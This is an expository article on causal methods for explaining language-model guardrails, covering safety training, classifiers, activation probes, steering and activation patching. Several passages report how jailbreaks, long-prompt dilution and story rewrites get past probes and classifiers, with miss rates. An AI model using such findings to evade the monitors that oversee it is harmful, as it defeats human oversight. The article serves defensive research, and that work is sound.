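# Causal Explanation of Language Model Guardrails

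## Guardrails, activations and three kinds of causal question

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It uses the conversation so far to compute a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. A sampling step picks one, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. The companies that run these models want them to refuse some requests, such as a request for help with a chemical weapon. A guardrail is any measure meant to keep a model's output within safe limits, and its most familiar use is to get the model to refuse harmful requests.

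Engineers usually judge a guardrail by sending it harmful and harmless requests and counting its mistakes on each. A causal explanation must also identify which internal states of the model the guardrail changes, how the change reaches the output, and when the guardrail will fail. Test results alone cannot supply this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, points out that two models can behave identically but compute their answers in very different ways, one of them by a brittle shortcut. Their scores will match until an unfamiliar input makes the shortcut fail.

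### Four kinds of guardrail

In safety training, developers train a model further, on examples or with feedback that rewards refusals of harmful requests, until it is likely to refuse such requests. This changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its computation and stay fixed during use. Nothing extra has to run when someone uses the model. However, a prompt called a jailbreak can still get a safety-trained model to comply with a harmful request. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) judge that current training methods are not robust enough on their own, and their employer, Google DeepMind, also uses monitoring.

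A separate classifier is a second model, often a smaller language model, that examines the user's request, the answer or both, and can block the exchange. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic rebuilt its classifier system. The older system had one classifier for requests and another that received only answers, so it could miss a harmful answer that looked innocent without its question. Hired attackers achieved 2 serious breaches in 226,000 attempts against a single classifier that received both together, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the older pair. The new rate is roughly half the old one, though it is based on only two breaches. The new classifier also cost about 50% more to run.

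A probe requires less computation. It is a small classifier that predicts a property, here harmfulness, from the model's activations, the vectors of numbers the model computes while producing its answer. Since the model computes these vectors anyway, the only added computation is the probe itself. Google has put such probes into the public versions of Gemini. In the final system that Cunningham and colleagues tested, a probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier. The system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, while its predecessor refused 0.38%. Anthropic puts the extra computation at about 1%.

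Steering changes the activations while the model runs, most simply by adding a chosen vector to them. *SafeSteer* (2025) does this separately for categories of harm such as violence or criminal planning, without changing the model's weights. *BarrierSteer* (2026) discusses hybrid methods in which a classifier trained on the activations also sets a limit on the steered activations.

Companies combine these measures. In September 2026, OpenAI described how it prepared its model Astra for release. It listed trained refusals, system-level classifiers and classifiers on activations, which it has used since the earlier GPT‑5.6.

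The four kinds of guardrail need different explanations. When a separate classifier or a probe blocks an answer, the model computes exactly what it would have without a guardrail, and an outer program withholds the result. The immediate cause of the block is a score above a threshold, but what the score tracks is an open question. Safety training changes the model's computation itself by permanently altering the weights, and steering does so by altering the activations during one run. Explaining how either leads to a refusal means tracing its effects through the network, which requires some knowledge of the network's parts.

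### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words). The model turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads carry information from one token's position to another, so the vector at "it" can come to reflect the noun the pronoun refers to. A multilayer perceptron then transforms the vector at each position separately.

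Neither part overwrites what was there. Each adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, from which all later layers take their input. Write r₀ for a token's starting vector, and a₁ and m₁ for what the attention heads and the perceptron of layer 1 add at that position. After two layers the residual stream there holds

r₂ = r₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂

if one leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalisation. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. A refusal comes about when tokens such as "I can't help with that" end up with most of the probability.

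Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can replace one term and let the rest of the computation run. Researchers call this an intervention, which means setting an internal state to a chosen value and observing the effect.

An activation with thousands of entries is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction is a line in that space along which some property is supposed to vary. In a two-dimensional example, the activation (3, 1) has a reading of 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6 along the direction (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. Adding twice the direction to the activation gives (4.2, 2.6), whose reading is 4.6. A linear probe computes readings of this kind, and the simplest form of steering adds a multiple of a direction to an activation. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that many concepts correspond to directions. Barez and colleagues class it among the field's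 working assumptions that nobody has rigorously proven.

### Two requests for an explanation

Suppose a programmer asks an assistant how to kill a child process, which is standard jargon for ending a program that another program started, and the assistant refuses. The programmer wants to know why it refused this particular request, while the engineer who maintains the guardrail wants to know how the guardrail works across all the requests it receives.

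*The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, a short note on computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal framework, illustrates the pair with two everyday questions. "If I take aspirin, will my headache be cured?" is about the effect of taking aspirin, while "Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?" is about whether aspirin caused a particular headache to stop.

Research on model internals is divided in a similar way. Much of it looks for circuits, which are subsets of a model's components and connections claimed to produce a behaviour. Barez and colleagues distinguish two kinds of study. The first seeks a circuit for a whole capability, which has to reproduce the model's performance over a set of prompts. The second traces how the model reached its decision on a single query.

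Answering one question may not answer the other. If steering raises the share of refused requests from 60% to 80%, it clearly has an effect, but most of the refusals would have occurred without it, and the programmer's may be among them. Conversely, a researcher might convincingly trace this refusal to the word "kill" and still not know how the guardrail treats a dangerous request that is politely worded.

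### Pearl's three levels, applied to refusal

Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) defines each level formally using a structural causal model. Such a model consists of variables, a function that computes each variable from its causes, and background variables whose values come from outside the model and supply all the randomness. In most subjects of study the functions are unknown, but in a language model they are the layers, which anyone with the weights can run one at a time.

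Let H be the activation at some chosen layer and position, and let Y record whether the answer is a refusal.

At the level of association, the question is whether activations predict refusal. The researcher observes runs without changing the activations and estimates P(Y = refusal | H = h), the probability of refusal among runs in which H has the value h. If this probability differs from the overall refusal rate, H carries information about refusal.

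The interventional question is whether changing the activations changes refusal. The quantity is P(Y = refusal | do(H = h)), where do(H = h) means replacing the function that normally computes H with the constant h and letting everything downstream run as usual.

Bareinboim and colleagues use a dice game to show that the two quantities can differ. Someone rolls two dice and writes down their sum and their difference. If the sum is 2, both dice show a one, so the difference is 0 and P(difference = 0 | sum = 2) = 1. If the person instead writes "2" for the sum whatever the dice show, the difference is still 0 only when the dice match, so P(difference = 0 | do(sum = 2)) = 1/6. The sum is evidence about the difference because the dice determine both, but changing the recorded sum has no effect on the difference.

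A confounder is a common cause that makes two things correlate without one causing the other. Rain, for example, leads people to carry umbrellas and also slows traffic, so umbrellas correlate with slow traffic, but confiscating them would not speed traffic up. Similarly, an early layer of a model might detect that a request is about weapons, which could both raise H and lead to a refusal by a route that does not pass through H. H would then predict refusal very well, but resetting it would not affect the refusal.

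Confounding can even reverse the apparent direction of an effect. In an invented medical example from the same chapter, 74% of patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32% of those who do not. Yet if everyone took the drug, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if no one did. Doctors prescribe the drug mainly to patients with high blood pressure, and in this population only people with a natural resistance to the disease have high blood pressure. The drug helps resistant patients and kills the rest. Most of the actual prescriptions were therefore sound, but an observer who had only the survival figures for treated and untreated patients would wrongly recommend the drug for everyone.

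Such cases are common, as Bareinboim and colleagues prove. For almost all structural causal models, in a precise mathematical sense of "almost all", complete data from one level cannot settle every question at the levels above it. Collecting more of the same kind of data doesn't help, but knowing the causal structure or running an experiment can. Researchers can experiment on language models at will. Setting H by hand stops the earlier layers from affecting it, so the weapons topic in the example above can no longer change H and refusal together. If refusals still change with H, then H affects refusal, at least on average and for the prompts tested.

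The counterfactual level returns to the single case. A user has sent a harmful request and the model has complied. Would this particular answer have been a refusal had the activation been different? In symbols, the question asks for

P(Yₕ = refusal | H = h′, Y = compliance)

where Yₕ stands for the answer that would have come about had H been h. To the right of the bar is what happened, to the left what did not, so the expression spans two versions of events. In medicine no experiment can sample from it directly. A patient who went untreated and died cannot go back and take the drug.

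To do this with a language model, one can run the same request again with H changed, but the second run samples with fresh random numbers, so the answer may differ for that reason alone. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) therefore separates the randomness from the model's computation. It describes sampling as adding a random bonus from a Gumbel distribution to every token's score, then choosing the token with the highest total. This reproduces the model's probabilities exactly. Given an answer that the model has produced, the paper's algorithm infers bonuses that could have led to it, then runs the altered model with the same bonuses.

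The answer to the user's question depends on how the model's randomness is assumed to work. Suppose the model can only refuse or comply, that it refuses a certain request with probability 0.6, and that an intervention raises this to 0.8. The user received a compliant answer and wants to know how likely a refusal would have been under the intervention. If the Gumbel bonuses are held fixed, the intervention can turn compliance into refusal but never the reverse. Compliant answers fall from 40 in 100 to 20 in 100, so half of them would have been refusals, and the probability is 0.5. If the altered model's random draws are instead independent of the original's, the probability is 0.8. Both assumptions imply the same refusal rates before and after the intervention, so measuring those rates cannot show which assumption is right. Ravfogel and colleagues defend the Gumbel version by its long use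 in models of human choice, which is a reasonable ground for a convention but does not show that a given system draws its tokens that way.

If the system always picks the most probable token, there is no randomness to hold fixed, and a rerun shows what would have happened under that exact change. A rerun also works for sampled answers if the random seed was recorded and the sampling procedure is known. But it does not show whether the change was the right one to make. Someone who asks whether the model would have refused "had it recognised the request as harmful" needs a value of H that differs from the actual one only in that respect. Such values are hard to find. When Ravfogel and colleagues generated counterfactual texts from GPT2-XL and Llama 3 8B, interventions aimed at gender also changed completions unrelated to gender.

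### Control and computation

Suppose a researcher finds a direction in the residual stream that makes the model refuse harmless requests when added to the activations and comply with harmful ones when subtracted. This interventional evidence establishes that the direction is what *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) calls a control handle, an internal quantity whose manipulation reliably changes behaviour. The evidence alone does not show that the model represents refusal there. That would make the direction a causal variable, a quantity that the model computes and then uses when nobody is intervening.

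An intervention that reliably changes a model's behaviour does not necessarily show how the model normally produces that behaviour. A stick through the spokes will stop a bicycle, but studying the stick would not explain how the brakes work. Barez and colleagues make the same point about refusal. They note that a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing need not be the only way the model represents refusal, or a complete one, and that other causally important structures may still be undiscovered.

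If a model's ordinary refusals depend on the direction, the activation along it should be low when a jailbreak succeeds, and a monitor could check for that. If researchers can steer refusals with the direction but the model doesn't ordinarily use it, a jailbreak may succeed through another mechanism and leave that activation unchanged. Steering that looked dependable in testing may then fail on requests unlike those the researchers tried. Successful steering is compatible with both cases, so researchers still need to establish whether a direction that controls a model's behaviour is also a variable that the model computes with.

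## Decodability: what a probe can and cannot show

A property is decodable when a probe can predict it from a model's activations, whether or not the model uses the information. Decodability is evidence of association, the first of Pearl's levels.

### What a linear probe measures

A linear probe multiplies each entry of an activation h by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant:

p = σ(w · h + b)

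The weights w form the probe's direction, b shifts its threshold, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the total into an estimated probability between 0 and 1 that a request is harmful. To train the probe, a researcher collects activations from labelled requests and adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels, without changing the language model's own weights.

Accuracy is the share of new examples on which the probe's output p, rounded to 0 or 1, matches the label. Many papers instead report AUROC, the probability that a random harmful example scores higher than a random harmless one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Both metrics measure the association between activations and labels in one dataset, and neither calculation involves the layers after h. Joshi and colleagues conclude that a successful probe is evidence that refusal is decodable from a layer, but not that the layer computes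 refusal.

A toy model makes the gap plain. Suppose an activation has two entries, both +1 for a harmful request and −1 for a harmless one, and the later layers compute a refusal score

s = 3h₁ + 0h₂

and refuse when s is positive. A probe with weights (0, 1) depends only on h₂ and classifies every request correctly. Now take a harmful request and change h₂ from +1 to −1. The probe's verdict flips to "harmless", but s is still 3 and the model refuses as before. Changing h₁ instead gives s = −3, so the model complies while the probe still reports a harmful request. Harmfulness is a confounder here, since it sets both entries and only one of them affects the answer.

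The weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½) all classify perfectly, so which one a researcher gets depends on the training procedure.

Real models also carry information that their task doesn't need. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compared models whose training task required a grammatical property, such as the tense of a verb, with models whose task did not. Probes recovered the property about equally well from both.

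### Control tasks and amnesic probing

The first worry about probes was that a probe might learn the task by itself, relying little on the model's representations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this on ELMo, a language model from 2018. Their probes assigned each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe can succeed only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

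A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes were almost equally accurate on real tags, but the second could learn almost any labelling of the words. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Anyone who chooses a layer by probe accuracy may therefore be choosing the one where words are easiest to recognise.

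*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the control task's assumption that a model's representations hold nothing useful for predicting random tags. The tags depend on word identity, which representations encode, so a high control score need not come from the probe. The paper replaced the trained classifier with a prompt and still reached 74.48% on random tags, although its other tests had ranked prompting as the method most faithful to the model.

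Researchers now tend to design controls for the specific shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which hidden states from a chain of reasoning would succeed when transplanted into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes outperformed this control, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

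A selective probe does not show whether the model uses the property that the probe finds. To test this, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (*Amnesic Probing*, 2020) deleted a property from a model's activations and measured how much its predictions worsened. They used BERT, which predicts words from the words around them, and edited the representation that feeds its word-prediction layer. They trained a linear probe for the property, deleted the directions it depended on, and repeated this with a new probe on what remained until no probe did better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. Before any deletion, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly.

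| Property | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy, property deleted | Word accuracy, random directions deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical role | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

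The row for phrase starts shows the toy model's pattern in a real network. A probe identifies phrase starts with 85% accuracy, but deleting this information does not lower BERT's accuracy at predicting words. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used the information, so the result applies only to one point in the network, not to BERT as a whole. When BERT had to guess a hidden word, as it does in training, the same deletion lowered its accuracy by about 0.8 points.

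They also report no correlation between probe accuracy and the importance of a property, but six properties are too few to detect anything but a very strong correlation, so the single clear case is better evidence.

The last row shows why the random control matters. Deleting grammatical role does severe damage, but it removes 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and deleting 738 random directions does nearly as much. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) re-tested the original procedure and found that random deletion did more damage in two of the three cases. Two newer and more precise deletion methods passed the same control. The reasoning behind amnesic probing therefore still holds, though some of its early numbers measure general damage.

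### Why an accurate probe can point the wrong way

More recent work explains how training can lead a probe to a direction that the model ignores. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, analysed linear probes for numerical properties. If one describes activations by directions that vary independently of one another, the weight that a probe gives to each direction is

weight = c / (v + λ/n)

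where c is the covariance between the property and the activations along that direction, v is the variance along it, n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. Without the penalty (λ = 0), the probe divides by v alone, and a direction along which activations hardly vary can receive an enormous weight.

In a sample of 8,000 examples, activations along a direction unrelated to the property will still covary slightly with it by chance. If the property and the activations along that direction both have a standard deviation of 1, the probe's typical weight on the direction is about 0.011. If the activations' standard deviation is 0.01 instead, the typical weight is about 1.1. The probe's direction then consists largely of noise from directions along which the activations vary little.

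Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B with people's years of birth. They replaced the component of one person's activation along the probe's direction with another person's, then checked whether the predicted decade of birth changed to match. The probe without a penalty predicted birth years best, with a squared error of 0.067 against 0.251 for a penalised probe. But swapping along its direction left an error of 13.7 in the predicted decade, the same as with no swap. Swapping along the penalised probe's direction reduced the error to 7.1, close to the 6.4 achieved by a direction trained specifically for such swaps.

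Some of the first probe's lead in prediction must be overfitting, because the probes were scored on the same data they were trained on. Overfitting cannot explain all of it, since the same pattern appeared in a small transformer for which the data contained every possible input of up to eight tokens. However, the penalty was chosen by its results in the swapping test, so a researcher who tunes a probe only for prediction may not find the good direction.

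A probe can also mix information the model uses with information it doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a truthfulness probe in Gemma-2-9B while the model was instructed to answer factual questions wrongly. They split the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. They ranked the features by alignment with the probe's direction, and again by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each one. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings.

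Removing 16 features that ranked high both for the probe and for influence on the answer flipped 13% of answers. Removing 16 that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing 16 random ones flipped 1%. On data not used for the ranking, the first two figures were closer, at 12.2% and 8.5%. Tiwari and colleagues chose the first group partly for its influence on the answer, so its larger effect is expected. The more useful finding is that the probe's weights did not identify this group. Removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's output about five times as much as removing the first group, but changed fewer answers.

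### The language axis and its random control

In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) went from decoding to intervention with a property that is easy to score, the language of the answer. The models were Qwen 3.5-2B (24 layers) and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct (16 layers). For each layer, Srivastav collected activations from 20,000 sentence pairs per language pair, found the 150 directions along which the activations varied most, and kept the one that best separated the two languages. The tests used 500 other English–Chinese pairs and 100 English–Spanish pairs, and the models generated 1.26 million texts across all settings.

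With d as the language direction (of length 1), Δ as the average distance between the two languages along it and α as a chosen strength, steering replaces h by

h + αΔd

A matched random control adds a vector of the same length as the steering vector but in a random direction. At layer 18 of Qwen with α = 5, steering English prompts towards Chinese produced answers in which 99.4% of the characters were Chinese, compared with 2.7% for random vectors. Steering in the opposite direction cut the share of Chinese characters from 89.0% to 0.1%, while random vectors left it at 86.6%.

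The second result would be hard to interpret without the control. A large enough edit can push activations outside the range the later layers were trained on, and the text may then lose its Chinese characters because it has become nonsense or reverted to English. Random vectors of equal length show how much of the change comes from the size of the edit alone. That effect was very small in Qwen, but random vectors did cause some drift between languages in Llama's late layers, so the same steering result would be weaker evidence there.

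The random-direction control is also fairly easy to beat, because in a space of 2,048 dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to almost any direction the model might use, including the language axis. Beating it shows that the axis differs from an arbitrary direction, but doesn't rule out that other meaningful directions would work as well, or that steering works through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use.

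Srivastav also removed the axis by setting each activation's position along it to the average. In Qwen's early and middle layers, the output stayed 89.0% Chinese. At the last layer the share fell to 17.6%, and in Llama's last layer it fell from 93.4% to 26%. An axis chosen because it separates the languages is therefore unnecessary in much of the network. Other directions may carry the same information, as Srivastav suspects, or later layers may rebuild it.

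The study has no random control for removal, and one would need careful design. A random direction holds only about 1/√2,048, or 2%, of a typical activation's length, while the language axis may hold far more. Removing a random direction would therefore barely alter the activation, so a fair control would match the amount removed as well as the number of directions. The study also reports no probe accuracy of its own and relies on earlier work for the claim that language is decodable. Its evidence is strongest for steering and weaker for removal, and it does not directly compare decoding with control.

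Srivastav also reports that steering a Spanish refusal towards English changed the language but preserved the refusal, and concludes that language and safety behaviour are independent in the residual stream. The paper prints one example, a harmless sentence about mice cured of diabetes that Llama had wrongly refused. Steering at layer 5 gave an English refusal, but steering at layer 9 gave an ordinary reply about mice. If anything, the example suggests that steering along the language axis can disturb refusals.

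### When prediction is enough

A monitor only has to flag harmful requests, so a correlation is enough. Doctors use fever to detect infections, although lowering a patient's temperature does not cure the infection. In the toy model above, the probe on h₂ would likewise be a flawless monitor. A probe can therefore be a good guardrail without a causal account of the model, provided that the correlation holds for the requests the probe receives in use.

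Google DeepMind's results show how much depends on that condition. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts, because training on long ones cost 22 times as much, and then tested them on other kinds of prompts. The simplest probe averages a linear score over all tokens. A second scheme trains the probe the same way but takes the peak of a running average. The version they selected weights the tokens within each window of ten and uses the highest-scoring window. For comparison, they also prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify the requests.

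| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long-prompt attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Attacks rewritten as stories missed | False alarms on ordinary long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, running peak | 11.4% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 14.2% | 13.6% |
| Selected probe, best window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

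The averaging probe fails on long prompts because harmless tokens swamp the harmful ones. If an attack of 100 tokens scores +5 per token and sits among 900,000 tokens of program code that score −1, the average is still −0.999. The running peak catches nearly all of these attacks, so the information was decodable from individual tokens, but it also flags more than one in eight ordinary long prompts. The selected probe avoids both faults and costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language-model classifier, but it still misses over 40% of attacks that another model has rewritten as stories. When Gemini 2.5 Flash handled the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain, the overall error fell below that of either classifier alone, though the error bars were wide.

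Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic trained a linear probe on all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They set the threshold so that the probe flagged 0.1% of ordinary conversations. In a test on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attack sessions, roughly 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe, nearly as few as against a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The attackers were not adapting to the probe, and it raised more false alarms than the classifier on harmless scientific questions.

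In a harder test, human attackers tried to breach the complete two-stage system, in which the probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. They achieved one serious breach in about 198,000 attempts. The probe and the separate classifier complement each other because their mistakes overlap less than those of two classifiers. The results are strong evidence that the combination resists attacks, but they do not show how well the probe would resist them alone.

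Developers can forecast a probe's accuracy on a larger model from results on smaller ones. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) measured the error (1 − AUROC) of probes on 20 models. With a million labels, the error of a probe that distinguishes true from false statements fell from 0.18 on a model with 0.5 billion parameters to 0.056 on one with 72 billion. Formulas fitted to the smaller models in a family predicted the error on the next larger one to within 0.02 in 72% of cases.

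In many public safety datasets, the words alone reveal the label, so a probe can score almost perfectly from a handful of examples. A high score on an ordinary dataset may therefore show only that its harmful requests use a different vocabulary. To get a fair measurement, Wu and Wei had to build their own dataset from pairs of texts that differ only in the words that determine the label, such as a request about printing passable banknotes at home and a matching request about stage money.

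A high probe score does not establish that the model treated the request as harmful, that any refusal depended on the probe's direction, or that shifting the activations along that direction would change the answer. A low score is weak evidence that a request is safe, as the averaging probe shows.

Attackers choose their wording to get past the guardrail, which can break a correlation that held for everyone else's requests. Kramár and colleagues concede that their methods do not much reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence. To know in advance which rewordings will lower the probe's score while leaving the request just as dangerous, we need to know what in the prompt causes the activations that the probe depends on. This causal question arises even for a guardrail whose only task is to predict.

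## Causal mediation and activation patching

Amnesic probing deletes a property from a model's activations to test whether the model uses it, but the deletion can leave activations unlike any that a real input produces. Activation patching instead overwrites an activation with the value the same model computed for a different input. Its logic comes from causal mediation analysis, which statisticians developed to separate the routes by which a treatment affects an outcome.

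### Total, direct and indirect effects

A mediator is a variable through which part of a cause's effect passes. Suppose a drug gives some patients a headache, and they take aspirin for it. If aspirin also acts on the disease, the drug affects the disease both directly and through the aspirin, which is the mediator. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann et al., 2020) adapts this example of Pearl's to language models, where the treatment is a change of prompt and the mediator is an activation.

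Call a prompt that produces the behaviour under study clean (a), and a similar prompt that does not produce it corrupted (a′). An activation M takes the value M(a) on the first and M(a′) on the second. Let Y(a) be the output on the clean prompt, expressed as a single number, and let Y(a, M(a′)) be the output on the clean prompt after a researcher has set M alone to its corrupted value. Four effects follow:

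- total effect: TE = Y(a) − Y(a′)
- pure indirect effect: PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)
- pure direct effect: PDE = Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′)
- natural indirect effect: NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

The pure indirect effect is the gain in the output from restoring M's clean value while everything else stays corrupted. The natural indirect effect is the loss in the output from replacing M's clean value with its corrupted one while everything else stays clean. The pure direct effect is the change in the output from changing everything except M.

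The names are easy to confuse because Pearl used "natural indirect effect" for what the list calls the pure indirect effect, and Vig and colleagues do the same. The list follows the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, who reserves "natural" for the effect measured from the clean run.

### Patching one activation

Suppose a model refuses "How do I poison a guest?" and answers "How do I greet a guest?" The harmful prompt is called the clean prompt because it produces the behaviour being studied, which is refusal. A researcher would test one attention head as follows.

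1. Choose an output metric. A simple one is the score (logit) of "Sorry" as the first word of the answer minus the logit of "Sure". Researchers call such a quantity a logit difference.
2. Run the model on one prompt and store the head's output.
3. Run the model on the other prompt and record the metric.
4. Run that second prompt again, overwrite the head's output with the stored value, and let all later layers recompute.
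5. Compare the metric from steps 3 and 4, then repeat for the other heads.

Denoising puts a clean value into a corrupted run, and the change in the metric is the PIE. Noising puts a corrupted value into a clean run, and the resulting loss is the NIE. If the logit difference is 4 on the harmful prompt and −2 on the harmless one, the total effect is 6. Denoising a head can raise the logit difference from −2 to 1, which restores half of the total effect. For the same head, it can also be true that noising lowers the logit difference only from 4 to 3, a sixth of the total effect.

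In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe denoising as a test of whether an activation is sufficient to restore a behaviour, and noising as a test of whether it is necessary to maintain it. They warn that the two tests are not symmetric.

### OR gates and AND gates

Two small logical circuits show why. Let M be the component under test and B the bypass, meaning every path from the prompt to the output that does not pass through M. Both equal 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. The output is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise.

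Suppose the model refuses if either M or B is 1, as it might if M and B were independent detectors of harm. Denoising sets M to 1 while B stays 0, which restores the refusal, so the effect is 1. Noising sets M to 0 while B stays 1, and the model still refuses because of B, so the effect is 0.

Now suppose the model refuses only if M and B are both 1. M might detect a dangerous substance and B a request for instructions. Denoising M has no effect, because B is still 0. Noising M stops the refusal, so the effect is 1.

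The gap between the two tests is the interaction effect, the part of a component's effect that depends on the state of the other components:

INT = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′)

This gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for the OR gate and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 for the AND gate.

| The model refuses if | Denoising M | Noising M | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| M or B is 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| M and B are both 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
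| M is 1, whatever B is | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B is 1, whatever M is | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a researcher only denoises M and finds an effect of 1, the result does not distinguish the OR gate from a model in which M alone determines the output. M is sufficient in both models but necessary only in the second. Similarly, a noising effect of 1 does not distinguish the AND gate from the model that M alone controls. Researchers need both tests to show that M is sufficient and necessary, and the conclusion applies only to the pair of prompts they tested.

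Sufficiency in this sense is also weaker than it sounds, because restoring a component also restores the results of earlier computation that it carries. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into "Prize". Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, because its value on the clean prompt already reflects the head's output, but denoising the head alone does not. In the extreme case, restoring the whole residual stream at the final position after the last layer restores the next-word prediction exactly, but we learn nothing about how the model arrived at it.

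### Gender bias and indirect objects

Vig and colleagues looked for the parts of GPT-2 that carry gender stereotypes. In their worked example, the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4% after "The nurse said that", a ratio of 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. They defined effects as proportional changes, so the total effect was 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To measure a neuron's indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt but set the neuron to the value it had taken for "man". This indirect effect is the PIE, although they call it the NIE.

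They also swapped "she" and "he" in sentences about two people with different jobs, and patched attention heads. Patching ten of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small had as large an effect as patching all 144, partly because many of the remaining heads reduced the effect. The mechanism may therefore involve more than those ten heads.

For these heads, direct and indirect effects nearly added up to the total effect, which surprised Vig and colleagues because the model is so non-linear. They showed that the sum is exact if and only if a component's effect is the same whether measured from the clean or the corrupted run (INT = 0 in the notation above). Neuron effects were far from additive in GPT-2 small, where the effects of single neurons summed to 4.0 but patching all neurons together gave 112.3.

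Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced a complete circuit in GPT-2 small. They gave the model unfinished sentences in which one of two names appears twice. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. The model assigned the correct name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3% of cases, with an average logit difference of 3.56. The corrupted prompts kept the sentence pattern but used three unrelated names, so no name was repeated.

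Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output with path patching, in which a patched value reaches only chosen later components. They found 26 heads and sorted them into seven classes. Duplicate Token heads detect that "John" has occurred before. Induction heads supply similar information with the help of Previous Token heads. S-Inhibition heads use this information to turn the Name Mover heads' attention away from "John". The Name Movers then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output, while Negative Name Movers make the name they attend to less likely. The seventh class, Backup Name Movers, appeared when the researchers knocked out all three Name Movers by fixing their outputs at an average value. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because these other heads had taken over the copying. The paper lists eight Backup Name Movers, but the number depends on the effect size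 chosen as a cutoff.

Faithfulness, the usual test of a circuit, measures how much of a behaviour survives when everything outside the proposed circuit is reset. A circuit can pass this test while omitting backup components. The 26 heads retained 87% of the logit difference, a shortfall of 0.46, while a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came closer to the full model, with a gap of 0.1. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that runs two identical circuits in parallel and succeeds if either does, so that a description of just one circuit is perfectly faithful but leaves out half the mechanism.

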